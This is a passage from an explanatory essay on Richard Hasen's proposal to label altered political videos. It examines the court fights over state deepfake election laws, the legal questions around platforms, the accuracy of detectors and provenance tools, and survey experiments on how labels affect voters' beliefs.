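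Montana's 2025 law covered AI-generated ads that depicted a candidate or party "with the intent to injure" their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns could not run these ads within 60 days of an election without a disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, sent out mailers showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, as KTVQ reported in *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Political opponents filed complaints against him, and he sued. The day before the August hearing, the state's election regulator conceded that the mailers were protected satire, according to Bartel's lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers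 Are Protected Satire*.

Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel anyway on September 16, 2026. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that her order stops the state from policing AI-generated ads by Bartel and his political committee. Because the order is preliminary, Watters had to decide only whether the law was likely to be unconstitutional. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, she based her ruling on viewpoint discrimination. In the California case, Mendez had said that such discrimination triggers at least strict scrutiny. A rule for negative ads burdens a candidate's critics but exempts flattering fakes. Hasen's label would apply to both negative and flattering fakes, including a clip edited to make a candidate sound more fluent.

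Minnesota's law is still in force. It bans certain deepfakes whether or not they carry a label, so it's further from Hasen's idea than the laws that lost in court. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block it while a lawsuit by a state legislator, Mary Franson, continued. The court refused because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), so the decision doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

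### Disclosures in campaigns' own ads

The 2024 injunction didn't affect another California law, AB 2355, which Kohls had not challenged. It requires political committees to put a disclaimer on their own ads, which WashU Law's *Political Media* quotes as "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." The requirement is the state's closest match to the sponsor disclaimers that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. It applies to organizations that have chosen to advertise and does not require anyone to predict whether an ad will harm a candidate.

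Even so, the reasoning in the 2025 judgment could threaten AB 2355. California had asked Mendez to review the satire label under exacting scrutiny, as courts do with campaign finance disclosures. He refused, adding that transparency laws that compel speech trigger strict scrutiny anyway. If he meant to include campaign disclaimers, his remark is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*. But the case was about humorists, and he said their speech was unlike campaign finance, so another judge could reasonably limit the remark to them.

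If courts upheld AB 2355, that would help Hasen's proposal only a little. It would show that the government can make professional campaigners label their own AI-generated ads. But the law wouldn't apply to the anonymous account that faked Ruth Alder's voice, because the account isn't a political committee, and it would place no duty on the platform hosting the video.

### California's law for platforms

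Of these cases, the dispute over AB 2655, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 2839, came closest to Hasen's design. The law applied to platforms with at least a million users in California over the previous year. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which opposes the law, describes how it worked. Users could report deceptive media about candidates, election officials and elected officials. The platform had to respond within 36 hours, then remove some of this content and label the rest. It also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find copies. Minor edits that didn't significantly change a clip's meaning were exempt.

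Hasen's proposal has a similar size limit, technology standard and exception for routine edits. The main difference is that he would never require removal.

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on August 5, 2025. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else posted. A newspaper that prints a libelous letter can be liable for it, but Facebook generally can't be liable for a user's libelous post. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez did not decide the First Amendment claims, and his order protects only the two platforms that sued, X and the video site Rumble.

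California argues on appeal that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no choice about what to remove or label and only requires them to obey the law. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking this choice away from platforms, and that any state could describe any duty as a duty to obey the law. The second point is strong, since California's reading would leave little of Section 230's protection against state statutes.

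A law requiring only labels might be easier to defend against a Section 230 challenge. An "altered" tag is the platform's own statement, so a penalty for omitting it arguably punishes the platform for its own silence, not for what the user posted. X Corp. disagrees, arguing that labeling is a form of editing, which the Ninth Circuit has said Section 230 protects. Mendez didn't separate the two duties. According to Courthouse News, he said from the bench that no part of the law could survive because federal law preempted all of it.

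If the Ninth Circuit agrees, a state that copied Hasen's proposal would probably lose there before a judge reached the First Amendment. This weakens his suggestion in *Cheap Speech* that states as well as Congress should pass these laws. Congress could add an exception for labels to Section 230, although Hasen doubted it would pass the laws he wanted.

California appealed on September 19, 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The rulings on both California laws are under appeal, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have decided either appeal by early December 2026.

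### Are platforms commercial speakers?

A federal labeling law could avoid the Section 230 problem but would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Hasen's argument under the Zauderer test depends on treating platforms as essentially commercial, and three appellate decisions are relevant to that premise.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back for a fuller analysis of what the laws covered. But the majority made clear that the First Amendment protects content moderation, as Masnick (2026) emphasizes in a commentary on the Florida case. That counts against Hasen's premise, though another part of the opinion partly supports his position. Both laws also required platforms to explain their moderation decisions to users, and the majority cited *Zauderer* when it told the lower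 courts to ask whether those disclosures were unduly burdensome. That suggests a platform can be an editor and still have to disclose some facts.

The Ninth Circuit was less receptive two months later in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state called this a transparency measure, but the court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Hasen could argue that his label is different because "altered" describes what happened to a file, while the reports made companies take positions on contested categories. But a company's report on its own policies is arguably closer to commercial speech than a label on a stranger's political video, so Hasen's label would more likely face strict scrutiny than the Zauderer test in the Ninth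 Circuit.

*Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) bears on whether a law should regulate platforms or speakers. Maryland had required websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish information about who bought political ads and to keep records for the state. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the newspapers that sued and said the law failed even exacting scrutiny. The court objected partly because Maryland had put the burden on the websites instead of the campaigns. Campaigns want to speak and will usually accept a disclosure rule to do so, but a website that earns little from political ads can stop carrying them, as Google had already done in Maryland.

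Platforms might react to Hasen's law in the same way. If checking and labeling altered clips were expensive or legally risky, a platform could delete them, which his proposal allows. Deletion would hurt satirists much more than a one-word tag would. The Fourth Circuit limited its decision to the news organizations in the case, so it didn't settle what a state may require of Facebook. But Hasen's 2020 wording covers any website with a large number of users, which would include the *Washington Post*. He could exempt news sites, but a challenger would then argue that the law favored some speakers over others, as Mendez found AB 2839 did.

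## Can altered media be labeled accurately, and do labels help voters?

Hasen's proposal assumes that detection tools will improve and that comparing a clip with its original can settle whether someone altered it. He wrote in 2020 that once the tools existed, deepfakes would be "surprisingly easier to solve" than ordinary written lies.

### Clips without an original

A wholly generated clip has no original to compare it with. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, PolitiFact examined AI clips of candidate James Talarico reading posts from X aloud. The posts were real, but the readings never took place. A fact-checker can establish this by tracing the posts and looking for the footage's source, but that is ordinary reporting and takes time. Labeling such a clip "altered" might also mislead viewers by suggesting that the posts were fake too.

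The politician shown in a generated clip is often the person best able to say that it is fake. If a generated clip shows Ruth Alder promising donors that she will close the rural hospitals, she is telling the truth when she denies it. But a politician caught on a genuine recording would say the same thing, so a platform that accepted denials as proof would make it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

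Genuine recordings could also be labeled as altered, because many phones now use AI automatically to sharpen or brighten what they record. Taken literally, "altered" could apply to much of the video on a platform. Regulators could extend Hasen's exception for ordinary cropping and color correction to cover automatic processing, but they would have to decide when a phone that fills in missing detail has changed what the picture shows. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

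YouTube avoids some of this by applying its "Altered or synthetic content" label only to sound or visuals that were "significantly edited or digitally generated". The Texas Tribune (2026) found the label on a video from a parody channel that often uses AI to portray public figures as children. A video that Senator John Cornyn posted, which used AI to show a rival as a show dog, had no disclosure. Limiting the label to significant edits exempts routine ones, but YouTube must then judge how much a change matters. Campaigns will dispute that judgment more often than whether the file was edited. Hasen's claim that alteration is objective is therefore stronger for outright fabrications than for edits.

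### Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

Detection software looks for traces that AI generators leave in a file and gives the file a score. The platform chooses how high a score must be before it flags a clip. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested published detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. Given a random fake and a random genuine clip, the detectors rated the fake as more suspicious between 45 and 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The detectors' makers had trained them with a target of wrongly flagging 5 percent of genuine clips, but they wrongly flagged between 10.6 and 15.1 percent of the genuine clips in this test.

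These were research tools trained on general video, and a large platform may have better ones. Cakiroglu and colleagues also built a detector that scored 94 percent, which suggests Hasen was right to expect progress. However, it still flagged 8 percent of genuine clips. They found that an uploader could fool most of the published detectors with changes too small for viewers to notice, either to hide a fake or to make a genuine clip look fake.

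*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic, government and commercial detectors on real political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. The paid tools did better than the free ones, but all of them had trouble. Simple manipulations could also defeat them, especially on video.

A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator hides in each image or recording so that software from the generator's maker can later recognize it. In an example described by PolitiFact, Google's AI model Gemini classified "most or all" of an image posted by the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, as generated or edited with Google's AI. A match is useful evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that media is authentic, because a faker can use another generator. Cakiroglu and colleagues chose freely available generators for their test partly because those generators left no mark that a detector could rely on.

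A provenance record shows how a file was made and edited. Under the main standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a camera or editing program attaches this record to the file, and a cryptographic signature makes tampering with the record detectable. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the standard, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, but taking a screenshot loses the record, and platforms that don't support the standard may remove it.

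Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu conclude that neither watermarks nor C2PA can reliably identify AI-generated election content at scale. According to their abstract on Legal Theory Blog, each method "fails precisely where enforcement needs it most". The abstract discusses detectors for text rather than video, but the two tests of video detectors had similar results. A campaign that wants to obey the law can use a generator that adds a watermark and leave the C2PA record attached, but the anonymous account that cloned Alder's voice has every reason not to.

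Huang and Liu would shift legal duties from speakers toward distributors and intermediaries, which brings them closer to Hasen on who should be responsible. But a platform required to label fakes would still need a way to find them. If speakers had to label their own altered media, the government would need detection only to catch those who didn't.

### How many campaign ads disclose AI?

Most large platforms currently rely on uploaders to disclose altered media, in effect imposing a private version of the speaker duty. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn tell users to disclose realistic synthetic media that could mislead viewers, and that in 2025 there was no clear evidence that platforms ran their own detectors.

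Campaigns often don't disclose their use of AI. By September 4, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in the 2026 campaign, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of them had no AI disclaimer. Sponsors had spent just under $80 million on the ads, up from about $20 million on 33 ads in a count published in May.

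The project calls its total an undercount. The researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers, which made disclosed ads easier to find, so the true share without a disclaimer may be higher than 69 percent. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, points out in an article posted by the Kansas Press Association that the count includes uses of AI other than deceptive impersonation and doesn't show how many ads broke a law or misled voters.

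Hasen's proposed law would cover only some of these ads, because the count includes broadcast television and his labeling requirement applies to platforms and websites. The law might also look partisan. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the count, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11 percent. Even neutrally worded labels could appear mostly on Republican ads, which would make it harder to persuade Republican voters that the labels are fair.

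### What a detector's mistakes would do

The effect of a labeling law depends on how many clips are fake and how good the detector is. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row starts with 10,000 clips of politicians, and the platform labels every clip its detector flags.

| Fakes among all clips | Fakes the detector catches | Genuine clips it wrongly flags | Fakes among unlabeled clips | Labels that fall on genuine clips |
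|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 1% | about 4% | about 3% |
| 30% | 50% | 1% | about 18% | about 4% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | about 0.1% | about 52% |

In the first row, 3,000 clips are fake. The detector catches 2,700 and misses 300. It also flags 70 of the 7,000 genuine clips, leaving 6,930 unlabeled. Of the 7,230 unlabeled clips, 300 are fake, or about 4 percent. A viewer who previously had to allow for a 30 percent chance that a clip was fake can now give an unlabeled one almost full weight, which is the benefit Hasen's lemons argument predicts.

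If the detector catches only half the fakes, about 18 percent of the unlabeled clips are still fake, down from 30 percent. A viewer who knew that figure would be better off. But viewers won't know how many fakes a platform misses, whereas the buyers in Akerlof's model know roughly how many cars are lemons. Someone who assumes an unlabeled clip is real would be wrong almost one time in five. The missed fakes would probably also do more damage than average, since the people most determined to deceive have the most reason to test their clips against detectors.

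When only 1 percent of clips are fake, labels can do little to reduce distrust, because a viewer who believed every clip would already be right 99 times in 100. Among 10,000 clips, the detector correctly labels 90 of the 100 fakes, but it also labels 99 of the 9,900 genuine clips. If it wrongly flagged 10.6 percent of genuine clips, the best result among the published detectors in *CivicBench*, more than nine in ten labels would be wrong. The real share of fakes across all video of politicians is probably much closer to 1 percent than to 30 percent, but it could be far higher among the damaging clips that surface just before an election.

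Mistakenly labeling a genuine, embarrassing recording of a politician as "altered" would be worse than not labeling it. The politician could cite the label as evidence that the recording was fake, which would increase the liar's dividend instead of reducing it.

Platforms could reduce these mistakes by having people check flagged clips before labeling them. In the last row of the table, reviewers would check 189 of 10,000 clips, which seems manageable for widely shared clips but would delay the label when speed matters most. Platforms could also require a higher score before flagging a clip, but then they would miss more fakes. Hasen's standard of "the best reasonably available technology" doesn't settle which kind of mistake a platform should prefer, so regulators would have to decide.

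### Marking genuine recordings instead

Platforms can instead use provenance records to label recordings they can show to be genuine. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose C2PA records support it. With this kind of label, a platform doesn't have to prove that a clip is fake, but unlabeled recordings look less trustworthy.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect mathematically. As more genuine recordings carry signatures, the liar's dividend disappears for signed recordings and grows for unsigned ones. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 clips are fake, cameras have signed 80 percent of the genuine ones, and no fake has a valid signature. The unsigned clips would then include 1,400 genuine clips and 3,000 fakes, so about 68 percent of them would be fake, compared with 30 percent before any clips were signed.

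Distrust of unsigned footage would encourage news organizations to use cameras that sign their recordings. It would also make it easier to deny old recordings like the "Access Hollywood" tape, or a video from a witness who had removed the signature to stay anonymous. Hasen's label, by contrast, gives viewers a reason to trust unmarked clips. The model shows what careful viewers ought to conclude from a missing signature, but it isn't evidence of how real voters would react.

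### Experiments with labels

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran the closest test of Hasen's wording in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). They conducted two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, such as one suggesting that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The post had either no label or one of several labels below the image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

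Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A change of that size would move an average participant to roughly the 40th percentile of belief among people who saw no label. Labels saying that an image had been "edited or digitally altered" lowered belief by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, and labels saying that AI had generated it lowered belief by 0.18. The "altered" label didn't significantly change how willing people said they were to share the post.

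Hasen had rejected the label "manipulated" as too accusatory. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, that label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. They didn't compare "manipulated" directly with the plain "altered" label, but their results suggest that a word chosen to survive a constitutional challenge may persuade fewer people. They also warn that labels might have less effect in a real feed, since some participants didn't notice the label even when they saw only one post.

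Those experiments used only misleading images, so they couldn't show how labels affect true information. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain true and false headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. In their first study, an "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and people also gave lower ratings to human-written headlines mislabeled as AI-generated.

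Participants assumed that the label meant AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect. An "altered" label with no explanation could cause a similar misunderstanding, because viewers wouldn't know whether someone had trimmed a pause or invented a confession. Results from headlines are weak evidence about video, though, since viewers may treat a recording as direct proof of what happened.

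Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked more directly at whether labels change trust in unlabeled posts. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the posts made true claims, and half had AI-generated rather than human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

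Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent of the time when it didn't. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group that saw no labels.

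This supports only part of Hasen's prediction that labels would raise trust in genuine, unlabeled media. The experiment found extra trust in false claims with human-made images, but no significant increase in belief in true claims with them. Hasen's label could also raise trust in false claims, because a genuine clip of Alder from ten years ago, posted as if it were from yesterday, isn't altered and would go unlabeled. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines, so the extra trust may be limited to images.

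Many participants also doubted the labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67 percent said they had noticed AI images without one, and 49 percent thought the system had wrongly labeled some human-made images. People who think a system misses AI content have little reason to trust an unlabeled clip. Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

None of these three studies tested the liar's dividend, so Hasen's claim that labels would make people less likely to believe a politician who calls a genuine recording fake is still a prediction. A direct test would show people a genuine recording and the politician's denial, and compare how many believe the denial when the platform labels altered clips and when it doesn't.

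### Voters who don't want accurate information

Guy Charles objected to the lemons model on the ground that many voters may not be looking for accurate information. If so, even accurate labels might not help. Charles (2020) had already argued in *Motivated Reasoning, Post-Truth, and Election Law* that party loyalty causes disagreements about facts, because voters tend to believe bad news about the other side and discount bad news about their own. On this account, a voter who already dislikes Alder may see the label on the hospital video as proof that the platform is protecting her.

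In 2020 Charles called more information a sensible response when candidates lie about their opponents. But he doubted that it would work when a losing candidate urges supporters to reject the result because of real or perceived irregularities. A label on a fabricated video of ballot stuffing might therefore be least effective just after an election, when the video could do the most harm.

The experiments give some reason to think that Charles's objection goes too far. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false posts even among people inclined to consider the warnings biased. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues deliberately left out clearly partisan posts, and none of the three studies measured votes, so the studies can't show how well a label works on a damaging fake about a candidate the viewer already hates.

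Daniel Tokaji, then a law professor at Ohio State University, was more sympathetic to the proposal. In *Truth, Democracy, and the Limits of Law*, Tokaji (2020) agreed with most of Hasen's recommendations but doubted that "such rule-tinkering will have a major impact". He questioned whether platforms could police false speech effectively, and the later detector tests support that doubt. Tokaji would put more effort into strengthening the institutions responsible for elections, including the courts, which still have to decide disputes on evidence. In the ballot-stuffing example, even if a label identified the video as fake, only an election office or a court could establish that the count was right.

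Hasen's reply to Charles, that efforts should focus on persuadable voters, applied to more than labels. In *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us*, he wrote that if Charles was right, the only hope for political stability was a coalition of the left and center-right committed to the rule of law, and he admitted that polarization made such a coalition harder to build. Focusing on persuadable voters also carries a risk for labeling, because they are the most likely to act on a wrong label or trust a fake the platform missed.
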